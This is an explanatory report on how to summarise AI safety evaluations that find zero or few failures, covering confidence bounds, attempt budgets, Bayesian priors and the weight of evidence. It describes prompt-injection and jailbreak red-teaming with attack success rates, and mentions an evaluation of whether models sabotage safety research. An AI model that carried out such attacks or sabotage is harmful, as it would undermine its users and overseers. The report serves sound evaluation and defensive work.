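# Summarising negative results from AI safety evaluations and red-teaming

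## Background: evaluations, failures and negative results

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI system for harmful behaviour, dangerous abilities, or weaknesses that an attacker could use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations broadly, as "systematic assessments" of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release.

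Many evaluations produce negative results, meaning that the testers observe few failures or none. A result with no observed failures is called clean. For example, a chatbot may refuse every one of several hundred forbidden requests, or a team of hired attackers may spend two weeks trying to get past its safeguards without success. The developer then reports "0%" or "no instances found". As in medicine, a negative result is good news, but how reassuring it is depends on the test.

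### Who runs the tests and who grades them

In the simplest evaluations, testers send a model a fixed set of prompts (the text a user sends to the model) and count the bad answers. Red-teaming is less regular. A red team, which can be a person, a group or sometimes an automated attacker, looks for weaknesses by any means the exercise allows, and a good one changes its approach whenever something blocks it. Much of this work aims at jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a system's safeguards and draw out content the developer has forbidden. Another common subject is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an e-mail. The attack succeeds if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) reads the instruction and acts on it.

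Developers do much of this testing themselves and publish the results when they release a model, in a document called a system card. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two different sets of safeguards. Its more than 200 pages cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, harmful requests, prompt injection and signs of deception, among other topics. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, but it also brought in outside testers, whose findings contribute to its launch decisions.

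Governments also test AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems. Its methods include automatically graded question sets, red-teaming by subject experts, and experiments with human users. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, which is a reason for caution when a single team finds none.

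A grader decides whether each answer was bad. The grader may be a person, a program that searches the answer for certain words, or another language model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the grader a judge and distinguish its verdict from what the testers care about, which is whether the answer really counts as undesirable behaviour. The verdict is often a poor proxy for this.

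Anthropic used several kinds of grader in a single system card. In the browser tests, a program checked whether the injected instruction had taken effect. In one hacking benchmark, the model under test also judged whether an exploit used the intended flaw. For harmful requests, Anthropic deliberately graded strictly, so some answers that discouraged drug use still counted against the model because they contained practical detail.

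### Trials, failures and the puzzle of zero

A trial is one test that either ends in a failure or does not. A failure is the outcome the testers are looking for, such as a harmful answer or a successful attack. In tests of dangerous ability, a failure in this sense is a success for the model. For example, when Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the model produced full exploits in 245 of 250 trials, which this report counts as 245 failures.

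Testers run n trials and observe x failures. The 300 prompts on a tester's list matter mainly as a sample of the requests that people might send. Testers want to know the failure rate, p, which is the true probability that a trial of a stated kind ends in failure. They cannot observe p directly, so they make a point estimate, the single best guess at the failure rate, which is usually x divided by n.

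Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction with a medical example. The survival rate in a study simply describes the patients who took part, while a claim about the treatment also applies to people outside the study and so requires an inference.

Two evaluations of the same model, using the same kind of request, could both find no failures, one in 10 trials and the other in 10,000. Both teams could truthfully report a failure rate of 0%, but the longer test would provide much stronger evidence. A model that fails on average once in every hundred trials would get through 10 independent trials without a failure about nine times in ten, but would almost never get through 10,000. Only the longer test would let evaluators reliably distinguish that model from one that never fails. A summary that gives only the point estimate therefore leaves out this difference.

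### The forms a negative result takes

When an evaluation uses a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is a count of zero failures. Anthropic sent 300 rule-breaking requests about elections to the model as it runs on claude.ai, its consumer chat service, and every response was harmless. When it repeated the test without the standing instructions that claude.ai gives the model, the harmless rate was 99.67%, or one failure in 300. Anthropic reported a margin of error of 0.66 percentage points for the 99.67% but none for the 100%. A difference of one failure in 300 could easily be due to chance, but the missing margin might lead readers to treat the perfect score as certain.

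Tests against an attacker usually limit the number of attempts, so a negative result means that no attack succeeded within that limit. For example, Anthropic built 110 browser scenarios and allowed 10 attempts in each, and no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest set of safeguards on.

Expert red-teamers often report how many hours they spent without success, typically searching for a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that defeats a system's safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding one, and an external bug bounty on the earlier Fable 5 found none after more than 1,000 hours, as VKTR reported. It is hard to assign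 a sample size to these results, because an hour is not a trial and the requests build on one another. Finding no universal jailbreak also does not rule out methods that work for a single forbidden task.

Other evaluations look for a particular kind of behaviour, and a negative result means that the testers confirmed no instance of it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that a later round, with 297 scenarios, again found no unprompted sabotage.

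A negative result can also come from comparing two groups of people. In an uplift study, one group works on a task with an AI system and another works without it, for example with only the internet, to test whether the system makes people better at something dangerous. The negative result is "no significant difference", meaning that chance alone could easily produce a gap as large as the one observed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, compared novices who used a language model with novices who used the internet. In micropipetting, the handling of very small volumes of liquid, the language-model group was somewhat faster on average, but a gap at least that large would turn up about 36 times in 100 if the language model made no difference.

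That does not prove there was no effect. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a time saving three times the estimate to a time loss about the same size as the estimate. On a cell-culture task in the same study, the language-model group's advantage was statistically significant. A small study can easily find no significant difference even when there is an effect, for much the same reason that ten clean trials are easy to get.

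### The attempt budget

Attack tests also need an attempt budget, b, which is the number of tries an attacker gets at one target before the target counts as having resisted the attack. This number is often written as k in published reports. In Anthropic's browser test, n is 110 and b is 10 if each scenario counts as one trial.

The number of trials, n, and the attempt budget, b, both go up when testers do more work, but n only counts how much they tested, whereas b is part of the definition of what they measured. Suppose Anthropic added a thousand browser scenarios of the same kind, still with ten tries in each. The test would still estimate how often an attacker with ten tries gets through, but the estimate would be more precise. If Anthropic instead kept the 110 scenarios and allowed 200 tries in each, the test would estimate how often a more persistent attacker gets through, and that rate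 could be much higher even though the model hadn't changed.

In the medical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would not show which treatment is better, however many patients had enrolled. The number of patients corresponds to n and the years of follow-up to b. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that the way a study combines separate attack attempts into one rate helps determine which quantity that rate estimates.

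An attack success rate (the share of targets, or of attempts, on which an attack succeeded) can't be interpreted without its unit and its attempt budget, because the budget can change the rate substantially. VentureBeat, drawing on the system card for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, reported prompt-injection results for the model working in a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. For a constrained coding environment, the same article reported a success rate of 0% "across 200 attempts". The graphical-interface figures suggest that this 200 is also the attempt budget, though a hurried reader will take it for the sample size. If it is the budget, the reader still doesn't know how many targets the testers tried.

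### Who relies on the summary

Developers read these results first, because they have to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Regulators read them too. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, and engages outside evaluators as part of it. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers or regulators can base important decisions on one. A customer that wants an agent to read its staff's mail would like to know how often a hidden instruction will get through, and will probably learn this from a table or a news story. Few readers in any of these groups will go through the transcripts.

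A common error is to read too much into a clean result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios. The article explains that the rate was zero only with a protective feature called Auto Mode switched on, and 3.7% without it. A customer who reads only the headline may run the agent without that protection, or give it access to accounts it shouldn't reach. A developer who makes a similar mistake releases a model with a fault that the tests were too small or too narrow to find.

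The opposite error gets less attention but also causes harm. A reader who distrusts every result of zero failures will dismiss 10,000 clean trials as readily as ten, which leaves developers little reason to pay for the larger test. Developers may also hold back a useful system or add safeguards that obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic knowingly accepts some of this obstruction with Fable 5.1, whose filters against hacking block some harmless requests because the company chose a wide safety margin.

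Blanket distrust can also hide real differences between systems. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but when it compared two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other.

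## What zero or few failures say about the true failure rate

When testers find no failures, a high failure rate is implausible, but a low one is still possible. The rates they can rule out depend on the number of trials, n, and can be calculated in a few lines.

### The upper bound for a clean result

The probability that a trial produces no failure is 1 − p, where p is the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about another, these probabilities multiply, so the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For 10 trials, this chance is about 0.1% if the model fails half the time and about 35% if it fails 10% of the time.

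By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5%. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have exactly that chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 10 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is 25.9%. If the true rate were higher than that, 10 trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

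The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the upper bound p at about 3/n. It comes from taking natural logarithms of the first equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. The rule overstates the bound in very small tests (it gives 30% for n = 10) and is almost exact from about 100 trials on.

The same reasoning works for a few failures: the upper bound is the failure rate p at which x or fewer failures in n trials would have a 5% chance. For one failure, the equation is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, which has no simple formula for p, but a computer can solve it quickly. Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper-Pearson method.

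| Trials (n) | Upper bound, no failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.66% | 6.16% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.063% |
| Shortcut for large n | 3/n | 4.74/n | 6.30/n |

The upper bound on the failure rate for 10 clean trials is more than 800 times the bound for 10,000. The table also shows that the bound is much lower for two failures in 10,000 trials than for no failures in 100.

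Physicians had this problem long before AI developers did. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule of three to a medical readership in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). One of their examples, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback revisit in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), concerns a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue easier to see on a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. In the 1990s, some surgeons were claiming zero mortality for their series of keyhole operations, and *Probability of adverse events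 that have not yet occurred* (*BMJ*, 1995) reminded them that a series without deaths does not show that the risk is zero.

Testers can also use the equation to work out how many trials they need. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the medical bound to AI red-teaming and calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% at this standard takes 299 prompts without a failure. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, the bound is 0.57%. Halving the bound takes twice as many trials.

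A bound is easier to act on when the testers have fixed a tolerance in advance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluation methods, reports a test of its procedure on 20 components where there was nothing to find, which produced no false signals. The paper compares the resulting upper bound of 13.9% with a tolerance of 20% set beforehand, and states that the result does not mean the evaluator has no false positives.

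Some reports give a larger upper bound for the same clean result because they use a two-sided 95% interval. This allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.025, or about 3.7/n. After 100 clean trials, the upper end is 3.6%, compared with 2.95% for the one-sided bound. The one-sided bound suits a clean result better because the lower end is already zero, the lowest a failure rate can be. Either is acceptable if the summary states which one it gives.

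### Zero across 129 browser scenarios

The browser test of Claude Opus 5 shows what the bound adds in practice. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. In its system card, Anthropic describes each scenario as a hand-picked environment, kept out of the model's training, that contained a prompt-injection attack from professional red-teamers. Anthropic selected environments in which the model would always see the attack, either in a screenshot or when it read a page. The attacker had 10 attempts at each scenario, and a scenario counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

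Here n is 129 scenarios, and a failure is a scenario that the attacker breaks within 10 attempts. With Auto Mode's safeguards on, x was 0, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or 2.3%. If the scenarios are independent draws from a larger pool of similar attacks, the result is compatible with an attacker breaking as many as one scenario in 44.

That condition is doubtful because Anthropic chose the scenarios by hand, and some may share a weakness or a style of attack. Those would provide less information than the same number of independent scenarios, so the bound should then be higher than 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts as trials would lower the bound to 0.23%, but that would be far too low because ten attempts at the same scenario are closely related.

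The unit also matters for the comparison with the unprotected model. The 3.7% that The Decoder gave for Opus 5 without Auto Mode is a share of attempts. Attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%, which is the figure to compare with a bound of 2.3%.

### Why the usual margin of error disappears

Most published error bars come from the standard error, which for a failure rate is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

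where p̂ is the point estimate, x/n. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side. When x is zero, p̂ is zero, the whole product is zero, and the margin vanishes whatever the size of the test. Zero failures in 3 trials and zero in 3 million both come out as 0% ± 0.

This probably explains the missing margin in Anthropic's election test. For one failure in 300, the formula gives a margin of 0.65 percentage points, almost exactly the 0.66 that Anthropic printed beside the score of 99.67%. For no failures in 300, it gives a margin of zero. The formula is already unreliable at one failure, since 99.67% plus 0.66 points is more than 100%. The exact method gives upper bounds on the failure rate of 1.0% for no failures and 1.6% for one, so the two results are much closer than they appear from the printed margins.

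The standard-error margin relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations follows an approximately bell-shaped curve. The approximation is poor when a test is small or failures are few. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper for emergency physicians, states that the common approximate methods do not work at all when a study records no adverse events.

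Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to test how reliable several kinds of interval are. They drew true rates at random between 0 and 100% and generated 80,000 artificial evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate, which statisticians call its coverage. With 100 questions, standard-error intervals that should have had 95% coverage had 92.5%. The bootstrap, which redraws the observed results many times to see how much the average moves, also fell short of 95%. It gives no usable interval when an evaluation finds no failures, because every redraw from a list of zeros is another list of zeros.

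A Bayesian interval, explained later in this section, and the Wilson interval both kept their coverage in the small tests. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error at each candidate value of the true rate instead of at the observed rate, so it does not shrink to zero width when no failures are observed. The exact method never fell below its stated coverage, but its intervals were wider than necessary, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend the other two.

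*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) makes a similar recommendation for tests of 15 to 100 items. Arawjo ran simulations on artificial data, including sets made up mostly of zeros, and on small samples from real benchmark results. He used the findings to set the defaults for evalstats, a Python package that chooses a statistical method based on the size and type of the data. For a single pass-or-fail rate, the package uses the Wilson interval. Arawjo found bootstrap intervals overconfident nearly everywhere and strongly advises against them below 100 items. He also set evalstats to report no statistics below 15 items.

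There is a good case, however, for using the exact method to calculate an upper bound from a clean result. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues averaged over true rates from 0 to 100%, while safety testers mostly deal with rates close to zero. After n trials with no failures, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, slightly lower than the exact bound of about 3/n. If the true failure rate is 2.7% and the testers run 100 trials, they will get a clean result about 6.5% of the time. Whenever they do, the Wilson bound of 2.6% will be below the true rate, while the exact bound of 2.95% will be above it. In a safety claim, a bound that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and the exact method avoids that error here by raising the bound about a third of a percentage point. The exact bound also remains valid below 15 trials, although after 10 clean trials it is 25.9%, which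 is too high to support a release.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% means that if testers ran many evaluations and calculated a bound after each, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rate. It does not mean that Opus 5's failure rate in the browser test has a 95% probability of being below 2.3%. Bowyer and colleagues point out that people commonly misread confidence intervals in this way. The method cannot give such a probability because it treats the model's failure rate as a fixed number.

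The distinction matters when readers see only some of the results. Suppose testers repeatedly run a 100-trial test on a model that fails in 5% of trials. About one run in 170 will have no failures, and every such run will give an upper bound of 2.95%, which is below the true rate. The 95% guarantee still holds across all the runs, because nearly all of them contain failures and have higher bounds. But if a developer publishes only the runs without failures, the guarantee doesn't apply to the published results.

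The 2.3% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of how often Opus 5 fails in such scenarios, because a model that never fails would have produced the same figure. The bound also covers only the uncertainty from running a limited number of trials. It does not account for any successful attacks the grader may have missed, or for any methods real attackers may use that the scenarios did not include.

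### Adding prior knowledge

Testers need a Bayesian calculation to state the probability that the failure rate, p, is below some figure. The calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes about p before the test, and updates it with the test result. For trials that either fail or don't, the convenient prior is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), because updating it takes only addition. After x failures in n trials, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The prior works like an earlier, imaginary test with a failures and b clean trials.

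The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n trials with no failures it becomes Beta(1, n + 1), and the failure rate then has a 95% probability of lying below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). This limit is almost the same as the exact bound, but it can be read as a probability statement about the failure rate, which is the interpretation people usually want. The mean of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2). This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next trial fails as (x + 1)/(n + 2) after x failures in n trials. The rule gives 8.3% after 10 clean trials and 0.01% after 10,000, while x/n is 0% in both cases.

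The uniform prior is only one way to express ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also common and gives extra weight to rates near 0 and near 100%. Observing no failures rules out the high rates and leaves most of the probability close to zero, so the 95% bound falls to about 1.9/n. Winkler and colleagues show that for the 167 patients, priors of this general shape can produce any upper bound from almost zero to 1.8%. The choice between such priors can determine the bound when there are no failures, though it would hardly matter with a reasonable number of them.

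They then try an informative prior, which uses what doctors already know. They assume that the new contrast agent is on average as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance of being less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the figure from the rule of three.

The upper bound for the browser test depends just as much on the prior. The table below gives 95% upper bounds under four priors, for 129 scenarios with no failures and for 10,000. The sceptical prior could represent a reader who expects attackers to succeed in one scenario in ten and gives that expectation as much weight as 20 observed scenarios. The optimistic prior could represent a developer who expects them to succeed in one in a thousand and gives that as much weight as 1,000.

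| Prior | Failure rate expected before the test | Bound after 0 of 129 | Bound after 0 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2.3% | 0.030% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 1.5% | 0.019% |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 3.2% | 0.047% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.027% |

At 129 scenarios, the optimist's bound is about a twelfth of the sceptic's. Most of the optimist's confidence comes from the prior's imaginary trials, which outnumber the real ones by almost eight to one. Ten thousand real trials remove nearly all of that advantage. They do less to narrow the gap between the results from the sceptical and Jeffreys priors, because a keeps its prior value as long as x is zero. The sceptic's bound is still more than twice the Jeffreys bound, though both are tiny by then.

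Statisticians disagree about which prior to use when a test finds no failures. Winkler and colleagues recommend an informative prior, because the uniform and Jeffreys priors give even odds, before any testing, that the failure rate is above 50%, which is absurd for most medical treatments. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior throughout, because reliable prior information is seldom available and a subjective choice can bias the result. The uniform prior suits a published safety claim better, since a developer choosing an informative prior would also benefit from a low estimate. A developer with good grounds for an informative prior can also report that result, with the prior stated, next to one that relies on the test alone.

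A high bound is not always the cautious choice either. James Smith, one of these statisticians, had a newborn daughter who was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Taking that bound as the actual rate, Winkler and colleagues calculated a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. When they instead used 1 in 14,000, the average from a prior based on expert advice, the probability was 5.3%. She did have the disorder, and the supposedly conservative rate had made it look less likely. A developer whose misuse monitor has never raised a false alarm could likewise dismiss its first alarm too easily by treating the upper bound as the actual false-alarm rate.

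### Comparing two small counts

People often use clean results to rank models. Suppose model A fails in none of 300 trials and model B fails in two of 300. The standard check is Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly. If the models are equally safe, each failure is equally likely to come from either model, so both will come from the same one about half the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.5, and the result does not show that A is safer. B would need six failures to A's none before the p-value fell below the customary 0.05.

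Fisher's test is overcautious in small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison. With uniform priors, the probability that A has the lower failure rate is about 88%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.5 percentage points in B's favour to 2.1 points in A's. A buyer with no other information might reasonably lean towards A, but these results are far from demonstrating a difference. If both models answered the same 300 prompts, the paired test that Arawjo recommends for that case helps only a little, giving a p-value of 0.25.

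A result of zero failures can establish a difference if the other count is high enough. In Anthropic's browser tests, Auto Mode reduced the number of scenarios that attackers broke against Claude Opus 5 from 11 to none, with a p-value below 0.001. With Auto Mode on, attackers broke one of the 129 scenarios against the older Claude Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. Chance could easily explain a difference of one scenario, so it is no evidence that Opus 5 is safer when both models have this protection. Anthropic prints the best scores in bold, but the caption warns that the bold type doesn't account for the margin of error.

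A non-significant result can also conceal harm. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to the user's state, compared plain models with models following an added policy. Human raters found one safety failure in 72 cases for the plain models and six in 72 with the policy. The failure rate was 6.9 percentage points higher with the policy (95% interval −0.6 to +15.7, p = 0.116). *PresenceBench* reported all these numbers and treated the possibility that the policy reduced safety as a hypothesis to test further. Summarising the result only as "no significant difference in safety" would have hidden that the data were compatible with an increase of more than 15 points in the failure rate.

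*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how much an interval can change the reading of a result. It reports a laboratory trial of novices with and without language models, the largest of its kind published so far. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people to the two groups and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without.

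The researchers reported no significant difference (p = 0.759). But the ratio of the two completion rates, 0.79, had a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If about 6.6% of novices can finish with the internet alone, that range would put the rate with a language model between under 2% and about 17%. The data are compatible with language models lowering the number of novices who succeed, and also with more than doubling it.

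The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models, but both groups fell far short. They later calculated that the trial would have had about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if language models had doubled the odds of success, and about a 73% chance if language models had tripled them. Because the trial would probably have missed a doubling, its null result offers little reassurance.

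Other results from the same trial point towards a modest benefit. A Bayesian model that combined the tasks after the fact estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The gap was wider among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (p = 0.025). Analyses made after the fact and in selected groups deserve less weight than the planned comparison, but here the planned comparison depended on nine people.

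To show that a language model gives novices little extra help, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable increase beforehand and then find that the whole interval lay below it. If the limit had been a doubling, this trial would have failed that test, even though more people finished without a language model than with one.

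## Whether the number of attempts should be stated apart from the estimate

A summary can distinguish 10 clean trials from 10,000 either by giving the number of trials, n, next to the point estimate or by replacing the estimate with a single figure that takes n into account, such as the upper bound. A single figure is shorter, and a busy reader may prefer it. Philosophers have long disputed whether one number can express the state of the evidence, and their arguments apply to safety tests with little change.

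### Two numbers for a state of belief

Charles Sanders Peirce argued in *The Probability of Induction* (1878) that "not one number but two are requisite" to express the proper state of belief. One gives the probability, and the other depends on how much knowledge lies behind it. He imagined a large bag of black and white beans. Someone hides one bean under a thimble, and a second person tries to judge its colour by drawing other beans from the bag, returning each one before the next draw. The chance that the hidden bean is white looks roughly even whether about half of ten draws or about half of a thousand are white, but the person can be far more confident of it after a thousand.

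He was arguing against the idea that belief should follow the balance of reasons for and against. Suppose the first twenty beans drawn from a bag are all black, which is a strong reason to expect another black one. After more draws, the count is 1,010 black and 990 white. Black is still ahead by twenty, so a rule that treats each bean as one reason would give the same confidence as before, although the bag now looks about half white.

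In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) used "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. New relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. In his metaphor, probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, while weight measures their sum. In a safety test, the unfavourable evidence is the x failures and the favourable evidence is the n − x trials without one, so the weight is n, the number of attempts.

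Keynes warned against confusing the weight of evidence with the margin of error. The margin usually shrinks as evidence accumulates, but it can also grow. If testers run 100 clean trials and the next one fails, they have more evidence, but the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 2.95% to 4.6%. Under a uniform prior, the standard deviation of their belief about that rate also rises, from about 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. A reader who judged the number of trials by the width of the interval would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

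In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper used the weight of evidence to attack the theory that probability is a degree of rational belief. *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) reproduces his argument, which he called the paradox of ideal evidence. Before a penny is tossed, a believer in the theory gives heads a probability of 1/2. After millions of tosses, almost exactly half of them heads, the believer still gives heads on the next toss a probability of 1/2. Popper concluded that the theory must treat those millions of observations as irrelevant to the next toss, which he considered absurd.

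The statistician Jimmie Savage wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox. The evidence leaves the probability of one head unchanged, but it changes the probability of two heads in a row. After millions of balanced tosses, that probability is 1/4. Without them, the coin might be biased, so a first head would be a reason to expect a second. If every degree of bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of two heads is 1/3.

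Stigler argues that Popper looked only at the average of the believer's distribution. The tosses leave the average at 1/2 but concentrate the distribution around it, and that concentration reflects the weight of the evidence. Keynes's definition also avoids the paradox, because he counted evidence as relevant when its parts bear on the conclusion, even if their effects cancel out.

These replies defend the belief theory, but they do not show that a single number is an adequate summary, because a reader who sees only the 1/2 cannot tell whether anyone has tossed the penny.

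Peden notes in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* that philosophers have no accepted formal method for measuring weight in general. He defends Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure it by how imprecise a probability is. Weight is easier to measure for repeated trials of one kind, because testers can count them.

### What the percentage loses

If trials are independent and have the same failure rate p, the probability of any particular sequence with x failures in n trials is

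p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

This expression does not depend on the order of the results, so two logs with the same x and n support the same conclusions about p. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, because someone who knows x and n would learn nothing more about p from the full log.

The observed failure rate, x/n, is not sufficient without the number of attempts, n. It is 0% for every test that finds no failures, but a test with more attempts can rule out lower failure rates.

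Printing the number of attempts (n) next to the percentage restores most of the information that the percentage alone leaves out, since a reader can multiply the two to recover the number of failures (x). Rounding can prevent this. For example, four failures in 10,000 attempts is 0.04%, which a table with one decimal place shows as 0.0%. Printing x as a whole number avoids the problem.

The two counts also let readers combine tests, which they couldn't do if each report gave only a rate of 0%. If two laboratories each run 100 clean trials of the same kind on the same model, together they have 200, and the upper bound falls to 1.49%.

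This argument depends on independence and a constant failure rate. Savage made a similar reservation about the penny, since a coin that tended to alternate between heads and tails could produce the same totals as a fair one. If all of a model's failures come from one topic or one tester, the log contains useful information that x and n leave out. That is a reason to report more than x and n, but it doesn't justify reporting the estimate alone.

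### When a single probability is enough

There is also a serious case for stating the estimate alone. In an essay published a month before *The Probability of Induction*, Peirce described a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. The first pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the second has 25 black and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black one everlasting misery. He should obviously choose the first pack, and he needs only the probability of a red card to decide. Keynes devoted a chapter to the weight of evidence but was not sure that it had "much practical significance".

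A company deciding whether to use an AI agent can be in the same position. If it will run the agent once, it can multiply the probability of a failure by its cost and compare the result with the benefit. The same method works for a thousand runs if every failure costs the same amount, because the expected number of failures is a thousand times the probability for one run. Given that probability, the number of trials used to estimate it doesn't change the expected cost.

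If x of n attempts succeed, the single number needed under a uniform prior is (x + 1)/(n + 2), from Laplace's rule, rather than x/n. Nobody can calculate that number without n. Even where the argument for a single number succeeds, it therefore counts against reporting 0% without n.

Often the costs are not proportional either. The first leaked customer database may do most of the damage, in which case the company wants to know the chance of at least one failure in its next m uses. For a given failure rate p, the chance that all m uses go well is (1 − p)^m. The company does not know p, so it has to average this over what it believes after the test. With a uniform prior and n clean trials, that belief has the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the average is

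∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n + m) dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), with p running from 0 to 1

The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

m/(n + m + 1)

| Clean trials (n) | Failure in the next use | In the next 100 | In the next 1,000 | In the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

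A system that had no failures in n trials has about an even chance of failing at least once in the next n. No attack broke Claude Opus 5 with Auto Mode on in 129 browser scenarios, so attackers have about an even chance of breaking at least one of the next 129. This assumes that the scenarios are independent and that the new attacks are of the same kind and strength, with ten attempts at each scenario.

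After 100 clean trials, this formula gives a 91% chance of at least one failure in the next thousand uses. Treating those uses as independent, each with the 0.98% chance of failure that applies to the next use, gives 99.995%. That figure is too high because all the uses share the same unknown failure rate. If the first few hundred go well, the rate is probably low, and the rest will probably go well too. Keynes made this objection to careless uses of probability theory. He argued that if a penny has landed heads 999 times in a row, it is reasonable to put the chance of heads on the next toss well above 1/2.

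Two systems can have the same one-use probability of failure and still call for different decisions. Suppose system A has no failures in 98 trials and system B has 99 failures in 9,998. Laplace's rule gives 1% for both, so a buyer should expect about ten failures per thousand uses from either. But A has a 9% chance of getting through a thousand uses without a failure, and a 5% chance that its true failure rate is above 3%. For B, both chances are close to zero. A buyer who loses the same amount with each failure can treat the systems as equal. One who would be ruined by a single failure should prefer A, although testers know much less about it. One who has enough staff to handle ten failures but not thirty should prefer B.

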